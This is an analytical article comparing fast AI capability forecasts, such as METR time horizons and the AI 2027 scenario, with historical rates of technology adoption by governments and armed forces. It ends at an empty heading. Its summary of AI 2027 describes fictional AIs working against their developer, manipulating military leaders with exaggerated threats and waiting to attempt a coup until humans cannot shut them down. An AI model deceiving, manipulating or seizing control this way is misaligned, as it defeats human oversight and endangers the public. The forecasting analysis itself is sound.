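# Fast AI forecasts and slow government: how capability predictions compare with adoption by states, militaries and regulated sectors

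## What is the gap between AI forecasts and government adoption?

The gap between AI forecasts and government adoption is the difference between how soon some forecasters expect AI to transform the world and how slowly public institutions tend to adopt new technology. The forecasters with the shortest timelines expect transformative AI within a few years. By this they mean AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ministries, armies, hospitals and banks have usually needed years or decades to adopt technology that already worked.

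Some people take slow government adoption as a sign that transformative AI is far off, while others think AI could transform the world while governments are still arranging to buy it. People also disagree about whether slow government is a useful brake or a liability. Much of the argument is flawed from the start because forecasters and people who study government mostly measure different things.

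### Capability, product, adoption, diffusion

Capability means what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models available at a given time, so claims about "the frontier" are normally about capability.

A ministry buys an AI capability as part of a product, which combines a model with a login, a contract, security controls and some connection to the files its staff work on. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise separate invention (new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots) from innovation (products that people and firms can use). They define adoption as the decision of a person, team or organisation to use the technology, and diffusion as the wider social process through which adoption rises. They expect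 diffusion to take decades, however fast the methods improve.

Adoption can mean access, regular use or integration. Suppose a ministry that decides disability claims gives all 10,000 of its staff a chatbot. They now have access, and the ministry can truthfully report 10,000 users. Some time later, 3,000 of them use it every week to summarise medical letters or draft replies. This regular use speeds up parts of their work, but each claim still passes through the same people in the same order and needs the same signatures. Integration comes when the ministry rebuilds casework around the system. Software reads each claim as it arrives, requests missing papers and proposes a decision, while caseworkers handle contested claims and check samples of the rest. This requires the ministry to change its case database, its rules on who may sign a decision, its appeals procedure and many job descriptions.

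There are therefore three reasonable answers to when this ministry adopted AI, and they may be years apart. The adoption lag, the time between a capability becoming available and an institution using it, depends on which level of adoption one means. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, similarly distinguishes individual employees using AI assistants from deeper changes in how an agency makes decisions and delivers services.

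Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, and total use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The same survey is the source of a popular claim that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years of going on sale. But that comparison ignores how many hours each person uses the technology, and that PCs were expensive while a chatbot can be free. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC on some measures.

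### What the forecasters predict

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, makes some of the fastest forecasts of AI progress. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superhuman AI within a few years. The group forecasts events inside AI companies, such as the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

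In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones and have no AI. That date is earlier than the one Kokotajlo gave in the spring for replacing coders, which is easier than replacing researchers. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

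The biggest reason for the change was a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the work. This evidence is less solid than one would like, given how many forecasts it moved, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also said that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling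 errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

Some people who take such forecasts seriously did not fully agree with the shift. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks it goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

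The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, got much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, and its median superforecaster put it at 2047. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that probability was 80%. Taken at face value, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, so the November study did not influence its answers.

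Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions and keep score, fall in between. In July 2026, its list of questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Another Metaculus question defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise this question because they think the result would tell us very little about AI's effect on the professions.

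So the forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 partly because they are for different events. None of these milestones requires a government to adopt anything. An AI company could build the automated coder, fulfilling that forecast, while our ministry's staff are still learning how to access the chatbot.

### Time horizons and doubling times

Measuring how far an institution lags behind AI requires a measure of AI capability. The most influential is METR's time horizon, which expresses capability as a length of task. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they estimated the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

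A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI system takes to do them, which may be far less. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours fails half the tasks of that length. Anyone who needs reliability will want a stricter threshold, which makes the horizon much shorter. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) gives its 80% horizon as about four hours.

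Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. Later estimates mostly support this. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 4 and 4.5 months. Four months is a reasonable round figure, and it multiplies the horizon by 8 a year, compared with a little over 3 for a seven-month doubling time.

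*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once AI companies could no longer raise the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as quickly as before. There was no sign of a slowdown by November.

Estimates of long time horizons also need care. METR calculates the figures on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from well over a hundred software tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that very long tasks are scarce, that METR often has to guess how long a person would need for them, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in the set. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated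 horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she still concluded from it that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was too low.

METR released a harder set of tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These numbers are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

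### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the frontier time horizon doubles every d months and an institution always uses models that are L months old. The frontier horizon doubles L/d times in L months, so it is 2^(L/d) times as long as the horizon of the institution's models.

| Institution's lag (L) | Frontier's lead if d = 7 months | Frontier's lead if d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
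| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 22.6 times |

A month makes little difference at either speed, but eighteen months makes a large difference, the size of which depends heavily on the doubling time, d. With the 3.6-month doubling time from the November accounts, eighteen months is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

The columns also show how an institution can fall further behind the frontier without slowing down. If it runs 18 months late under both the old trend and the new one, the frontier's lead over it grows from about 6 times to about 23 times. To keep the lead at 6 times, the institution would have to cut its lag to a little over ten months.

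If the doubling time holds steady, the ratio doesn't depend on the date, but the absolute gap grows. With a doubling time of four months (d = 4) and a lag of 12 months, the institution is three doublings behind, a ratio of 8. When the frontier horizon is 16 hours, the institution's is 2 hours, a difference of 14 hours. A year later the horizons are 128 and 16 hours, a difference of 112 hours. After another year they are 1,024 and 128 hours, a difference of 896 hours.

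Vaintrob expects the US government's AI gap with the private sector to widen, partly because, if capabilities grow faster than linearly, "lagging by a fixed amount of time will translate to a growing capability gap". This is correct for the absolute gap. A fixed delay produces a constant difference under linear growth, but an increasing one under any growth that keeps getting steeper. Under exponential growth with a fixed delay, the ratio stays constant. For the ratio to grow too, either the doubling time has to shrink or the institution's lag has to lengthen. Measured in time, the gap under a fixed delay stays at L months regardless of how capabilities grow.

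The best way to measure the gap depends on the institution's purpose. If our ministry handles claims with year-old models, claimants get each improvement a year late, so the delay in time is the natural measure. A regulator that has to check the work of AI companies is in a worse position. In the example above, it would end its second year with a tool that handles 128-hour tasks, while the companies' models handle 1,024-hour tasks.

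Besides her argument from a fixed lag, Vaintrob expects the lag itself to lengthen, because firms that use AI well earn money and experience that make the next step easier, and because AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) may be especially hard to deploy in government. She names three things that could stop the gap from widening: adoption becoming a top national priority, government taking more direct control of AI development, or a major plateau in AI progress. In the formula, a plateau makes d very large, so the ratio falls towards 1 without any change in the institution.

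### What the sum leaves out

"Twenty-three times ahead" means that the tasks are 23 times as long, not that the model is 23 times as good or as useful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no unit that stands for the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does. If he is right, "the gap doubled" is true of the task lengths but only a loose guide to anything else.

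METR's original measurements also covered only software engineering and research tasks, and AI capability varies greatly between types of task, as METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). AI looks weaker at work that calls for judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of a ministry's work is closer to this than to fixing code that a computer can check, so a doubling time for software tasks is little guide to how quickly AI gets better at weighing a disputed disability claim.

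Even in software and research, AI agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This is fast progress, but the task length at which agents succeed half the time is still a few hours at most, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. For 80% success, Naam estimates a task length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the discrepancy arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may need only a tenth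 as long. The rest is a reason to be careful about the word "lag", because when an agency holds off on a tool that does well in tests, the agency may be slow or the tool may not yet be able to do its job.

The formula also takes L to be the age of the model in use, not how late the institution started. A late buyer can go straight to the newest model. If our ministry signs its first contract 18 months after everyone else and gets this month's release, its staff have caught up on the day they log in, at least in access. After that, the gap depends on how often the ministry updates. If it approves a new model once a year and each approval takes a month, then with d = 4 the frontier's lead is 1.2 times just after each update and grows to about 9.5 times just before the next.

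A ministry that buys AI late can start with the newest model, but it still has to rebuild its old case database, signature rules and appeals procedure. That work takes about as long for a late buyer as for an early one.

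## What do the fast forecasts assume about governments and armed forces?

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander wrote it. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models (Agent-1 to Agent-5) do more and more of its AI research. Governments appear at nearly every stage. The US government is slow and poorly informed for most of the story up to autumn 2027, then moves very fast.

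### Slow adoption until autumn 2027

In AI 2027, the Pentagon begins contracting OpenBrain directly for research, data analysis and cyber work in late 2026, but bureaucracy and the purchasing process slow integration. In a note, the authors specify an Other Transaction agreement, which falls outside the standard federal purchasing rules, with a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. They chose this arrangement to be concrete and aren't at all confident in it. The general prediction looks good so far, since chatbots spread quickly through the US military in 2026 while weapons and core systems changed much more slowly.

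In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027 but does not release it. Outside the company, only Chinese spies and about 50 US officials know what it can do. Of those officials, 15 work in the White House, 5 in the US AI Safety Institute, and 10 each in the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the cyber defence agency CISA. In February, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract, but too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2.

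AI 2027 assumes that only the executive branch could stop OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, so OpenBrain works hard to keep that branch happy. In a note, the scenario dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too badly informed.

In May, the Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. The government rushes the clearances through, and most employees get theirs in time. The rest of the government learns about the new models only slowly. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had an agreement to see models before deployment, learns nothing, because OpenBrain counts only external releases as deployment.

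In the scenario AI 2027, algorithmic research at the fictional company OpenBrain is 25 times as fast by August 2027 as it would be without AI, so a year of progress takes about two weeks. The armed forces have tried older models for data analysis and surveillance, but they still haven't put the latest ones into their command networks.

### Fast adoption afterwards

In October, a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, while the White House takes some control through an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. It does this without a new law by amending the Other Transaction agreement from 2026, so a contract that had been slow and unimportant becomes the legal basis for joint control of the most powerful AI in the world.

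The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and *AI 2027* splits into two endings. In the race ending, which the authors thought more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, with special copies on secure servers for classified work. Almost all of them use it for hours every day.

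In AI 2027's scenario, an AI called Agent-5 convinces the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises that weapons to resist them will be ready within a few months. Commands put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up AI deployment across the armed forces and the arms industry. America and China both set up special economic zones, where their governments waive red tape and AI plans the construction of factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Some institutions still lag, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). New medicines arrive every week and get through the FDA faster than ever, but AI 2027 still calls its speed "excruciatingly slow".

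The slowdown ending also assumes that the government acts quickly. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the US merges its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more computing power, and brings in outside researchers to help make the models safe. It has to do this while it leads China by only a few months.

### Which steps need fast institutions?

| When | Step in the scenario | Must a public institution move fast? |
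|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to September 2027 | AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research, from 1.5 times to 50 times | No |
| Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | China brings its best AI researchers into one national project | Yes, within about a year |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon contracts OpenBrain | No, and integration is slow |
| May 2027 | OpenBrain's staff get security clearances | Yes, within two months |
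| October 2027 | The White House sets up the Oversight Committee | Yes, within weeks |
| December 2027 | Senior officials rely on Agent-5, including for classified work | Yes, within a month or two of its completion |
| 2028 | The armed forces deploy Agent-5 and its weapons | Yes, within months |
| 2028 | Governments waive rules for robot factories | Yes, within months |
| 2028 | The FDA approves new medicines | No, and it remains a bottleneck |
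| Slowdown ending | The US merges its leading AI projects | Yes, within months |

The rest of the scenario depends on the first row, which takes place inside one company's data centres. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by the end of 2027. Agent-4 would probably have arrived at about the same time even if the Pentagon had never bought anything from OpenBrain. So evidence that governments are slow to buy AI doesn't count against this part of the forecast. Someone who doubts it has to argue that AI research can't speed up as much as the scenario assumes.

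This half of *AI 2027* assumes that governments won't intervene. The story would have gone very differently if the president had nationalised OpenBrain in February or Congress had banned its research. Because the scenario depends on public institutions being slow, a reader who thinks governments are always slow should find this part easier to believe.

Transformative AI, meaning AI that has changed the economy and the balance of power, comes later, in 2028. It depends on adoption, because armies have to deploy the weapons and someone has to allow the factories to be built. A reader who doubts that governments can move quickly could accept every date up to December 2027 and still think the events of 2028 would take ten years.

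Some of the fast steps also matter more to the scenario than others. AI 2027 predicts that losing staff who fail to get a clearance would hurt OpenBrain only somewhat, because AI does most of the work by then. If clearances took a year, the government would have to waive the rule or sideline most of OpenBrain's staff, and neither would obviously stop the research. Military deployment and the economic zones matter much more. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup but holds back because humans might still manage to "pull the plug". By 2029, after a year of building robots and weapons, humans can no longer do so.

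### Why would slow institutions become fast?

The scenario gives several reasons for the change. Agent-5 is far more useful than anything officials had before, and they can start using it at once through chat and video calls. It is also very good at lobbying and helps OpenBrain through the bureaucracy. The armed forces fear losing to China. In the economic zones, governments suspend their rules instead of trying to follow them faster.

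Agent-5's usefulness is a good reason to expect fast access and regular use, but a weaker reason to expect integration. A minister can take advice from a chatbot without changing anything about the ministry. To integrate Agent-5, the armed forces would have to change who may order an attack and how weapons connect to command networks, and then train people to work with the new system. A superintelligence could presumably do the design work in days, but the scenario also needs commanders to trust it with those decisions within months, and fear of China would have to be the main reason they do.

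In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland says that if one country doesn't put AIs in charge and build up its industry, another will, and will wreck the first. This argument is stronger for armies than for most ministries, since a slow benefits office has no rival that might destroy it. Even for armies, it holds only if the rival country is actually racing to do these things.

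In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government is the first to act. In mid-2026 its leader, who had preferred manufacturing to software, commits fully to the AI race and starts to nationalise AI research. Over 80% of the country's new AI chips go to a single site. However, Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI across manufacturing, healthcare, government services and other sectors (*China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge*). They could still change their minds, as the scenario's leader does from a similar starting position. But the testimony is evidence against China's full commitment to the race, which is important to the scenario because the fear that China is only months behind is the main argument for continuing at the 6–4 vote and for the military deployment that follows.

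### How seriously did the authors mean it?

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the most important high-level points, among which he included government involvement. He expected many of the specific details to be wrong. On this reading, growing government involvement is a prediction, while the two-month clearances and the 6–4 vote are illustrations.

He also explained that OpenBrain involves the government because the company wants good relations with officials and could use the government's help to protect the models from theft. It would also be in trouble if officials later discovered that it had hidden very capable AI from them. This seems right to me for a company whose lead depends on the President's goodwill, and it means officials can learn about a new model long before their departments can use it.

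The slowdown ending was harder to write. The team tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but Lifland said they had trouble finding one that seemed realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were hard to make.

The government passages in AI 2027 have less evidence behind them than the rest. AI 2027 comes with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after automated coding, AI goals and security, but none of how fast governments adopt AI. Those passages are based on wargames, expert feedback and the authors' own judgement. AI 2027 also says that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. The Pentagon's slow integration of AI falls before that date, while nearly all of the fast state action falls in the more speculative period after it.

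### What the authors' grading covers

Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, and they thought that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

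The 0.65 is an average of quite different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the forecast for mid-2025 was 85% and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was well behind the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which would otherwise have too much weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 0.75.

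None of the results they discuss concerns government adoption, which would have been too early to grade because the scenario's first Pentagon contract with OpenBrain comes in late 2026. In one passage they graded, OpenBrain reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests, but their comment is about hacking and biological weapons. During 2026 they planned to follow company revenues and valuations, time horizons and other benchmarks, and AI's effect on research speed, none of which measures government adoption. The claim that AI 2027 is running at 65% of its predicted pace is therefore about AI and the companies that make it, and is no evidence either way about the Pentagon.

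At 65% of the pace, the nine months from January to October 2027 would stretch to about 14, and officials would have five more months to understand what was happening. Slower AI progress therefore makes the fast government steps less implausible. The extra time may not last, because the group has since moved its forecasts earlier again.

### A state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected more of the state in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, as quoted in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a forecasting workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. By AGI he meant a system that could make ten years' worth of human progress on AI algorithms in less than one year. In *AI 2027*, the government first buys from OpenBrain, then protects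 it, and finally helps manage it, but OpenBrain builds the AI. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore depends much more on the government acting quickly, because the state has to organise a project at about the time AGI arrives.

His idea gained official support later in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress has also considered a far more modest step. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* describes a proposal for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. Private companies still build the frontier models, but Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call him wrong. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's major predictions and found three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly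 wrong, his expectation that open-source models would fade.

The workshop's 11 participants estimated the probability of a state-led project. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose previous employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory. In a three-hour online session, they made individual forecasts, saw each other's reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and forecast again. They did not have to agree, and the organisers averaged their final forecasts.

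The resulting forecast was a 34% probability that a project led by the US government builds and acquires the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the US by the end of 2035. The organisers called the system AIR-10, and counted only progress on algorithms and model designs, not improvements in hardware. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results blind.

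Development of a model is "led by the government" here only if the government decides whether and when to start or stop it, and also acquires the finished model to use as it chooses. It would not count if the President could halt training but left the company to deploy the result. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any model with military uses would not be enough either, nor would buying a model after it was finished.

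The participants split the 34% into 14% for a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9% for a single willing contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for nationalisation midway and 3% for legal compulsion. They gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a state-led project if there was one. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives a chance of about 16% that a military or intelligence project gets there first.

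The participants were very unsure. Each gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the probability an ideal forecaster with all the available information would assign. The 90% interval of 11% to 61% is also an average, taken across those ranges. The experts' average estimate was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%, and few participants changed their minds after the discussion.

Historical data pointed to a higher number. The organisers had collected 35 American innovations and counted how many came from government-led projects. The share was 78% for megaprojects, 63% for ambitious scientific technologies, 57% for technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies and 23% for past AI systems. Weighting the five groups equally gives an estimate of 59%. Eight participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but the final average stayed far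 below 59%.

Timing was one of their main reasons. Four of the 11 said that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could carry out a plan to build it. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and three thought it more likely to acquire a system that already existed. Three gave national security as a reason the government might build it, particularly the prospect of China catching up with the US.

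This is a problem for anyone who expects both very fast AI progress and a state-led project, as Aschenbrenner did. The sooner AIR-10 arrives, the less time the government has to take charge of building it. The 34% covers arrival dates up to 2035, so the participants' reasoning suggests a lower figure for a system that arrives in 2027, unless a crisis makes the government act unusually fast.

*AI 2027* is in the other 66%. OpenBrain's AI reaches a tenfold speed-up in June 2027. At that point the government has a contract and some security staff inside the company, but it has no formal say over training, and the Oversight Committee is set up four months later.

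## How fast have governments and armies taken up earlier technologies?

In *AI 2027*, armed forces deploy new weapons within months. History gives some idea of how unusual that would be, but most long-run figures cover whole economies rather than governments.

### Electric factories

The standard example of slow diffusion is the electric factory. Edison's first generating stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the power for factory machinery, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), and they took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

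In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how they moved to small motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. These motors used less energy, but Devine thought the greater output from the same capital and labour mattered more.

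Once machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, owners could put the whole factory on one floor and arrange it around the flow of materials. Workers who could start and stop their own machines needed more training and different contracts, according to the History News Network's summary of David's work. Productivity growth in American manufacturing passed 5% a year in the 1920s, four decades after electricity went on sale. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the acceleration to this new kind of factory.

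A factory with one big electric motor used electricity every day but had not integrated it. Our ministry is at a similar stage when its caseworkers only use a chatbot to draft letters. Factory owners had a natural moment to switch when their steam engines and buildings wore out, but age does not force a ministry to replace its appeals procedure.

### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones and the internet. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

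Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption date from the way use of a technology grew later. In simplified form, the equation in their 2008 draft is:

m = a + bt + c ln(t − T) + terms for national income

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t (the tonnage of steamships, for example), and T is the year of adoption. The constant a varies by country and accounts for how heavily each one uses the technology, so a country doesn't count as late merely because it has few ships. The slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T), which is 0.2 five years after adoption and 0.02 after fifty. A country whose growth is still slowing quickly must therefore have started recently.

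Comin and Hobijn date steamships and motorships from a patent of 1788. They estimate that the US adopted them in 1813 (a lag of 25 years), Argentina in 1868 (80 years), Japan in 1901 (113 years) and Nigeria in 1959 (171 years). These dates best fit the later growth in each country's use of the ships, and its first steamship may have arrived earlier.

The main results cover only the 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology for which the method gave plausible and precise estimates. In the draft, the mean lag was 47 years and the median 35, so some very long lags pull the average up. The lag shortened by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology appeared. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

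Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the exercise with 31 technologies and 139 countries and got a mean lag of 41 years. Some of their averages are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Mean adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Car | 1885 | 39 years |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 years |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years |
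| Electric car | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 years |

The 4G figure measures access only in a very weak sense, because Fink and colleagues count everyone a network covers, including people who don't own a phone. Operators could also put 4G equipment on masts they already had, which helped them extend coverage quickly. The paper's headline figure of 15 years for technologies since 2000 seems inconsistent with its estimates for the only two such technologies it covers, 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G.

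Electric cars have a long adoption lag partly because Fink and colleagues count from a 1973 General Motors prototype, decades before most people could sensibly buy one. The starting date matters just as much for AI, since neural networks go back to the 1950s and ChatGPT to 2022. Counting from 2022 and extending the paper's trend line for advanced economies gives a lag of about ten years. The line explains only a fifth of the variation in past lags, so I wouldn't rely much on this estimate beyond its order of magnitude.

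All these estimates are for countries, where the first users may be firms or households. A government's own lag can therefore be longer than the national one, or shorter for a military invention.

### Why some military innovations spread slowly

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more an armed force has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The financial cost depends mainly on the price per unit, and is lower if civilians also use the technology. The organisational change comes from new doctrine, education and training. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz judges a force's capacity for such change by how broadly it defines its mission, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without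 a change of regime or a major defeat.

Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require comparatively little reorganisation, while suicide terrorism costs little but requires much more reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and extensive reorganisation, because a carrier is of little use without escorts, crews who can launch and recover aircraft quickly, and commanders who plan battles around aircraft instead of guns. The Soviet Union had the money, and naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones. Al Jundi's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* attributes this partly to the organisational demands of running a dominant navy.

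Such innovations tend to favour whoever already has them, because high unit costs keep poorer rivals out and the difficulty of reorganising gives the first adopter a longer lead.

The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz never quite defines organisational capacity, so readers may be tempted to infer it from successful adoption, which would make the theory impossible to disprove. Horowitz also sets such a high bar for adopting the aircraft carrier that France fails it, despite operating one with catapults and jets. The reviewer's best objection is that the theory gives little weight to how badly a state wants the technology, which could help explain why North Korea has nuclear weapons despite being very poor.

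Horowitz doesn't think of AI as a single innovation of this sort. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares it to electricity and the combustion engine, and he told ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that it is "not a specific widget". One can still apply his theory to particular uses. A chatbot should spread quickly because it is cheap, civilians already use it, and a staff officer can start using it without changing anyone else's job. A system that chooses targets should spread slowly, even if the software costs the same, because it requires new doctrine, training and rules about who is responsible.

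### Does invention or diffusion make a country powerful?

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology (one with uses throughout the economy) by spreading it widely, whether or not it invented the technology. One of his cases is how the US overtook Britain around 1900. Germany led in some new science-based industries, such as chemicals, but the US spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

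Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the argument to armed forces in *Engines of power*, treating military effectiveness as the counterpart of economic productivity. They argue that AI resembles electricity because it is pervasive, keeps improving and combines well with other technologies, and they criticise other scholars for analysing it as a narrow advance like the aircraft carrier.

If Ding is right, the US could have the best AI models and still lose ground to a country that uses slightly worse ones more widely. Slow government adoption would then harm even the country whose companies lead. However, the technologies in Ding's cases took decades to produce their main benefits, which gave followers time to catch up. It is unclear how far the pattern applies to AI, whose frontier has moved quickly in the last two years.

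### How long does a new weapon take?

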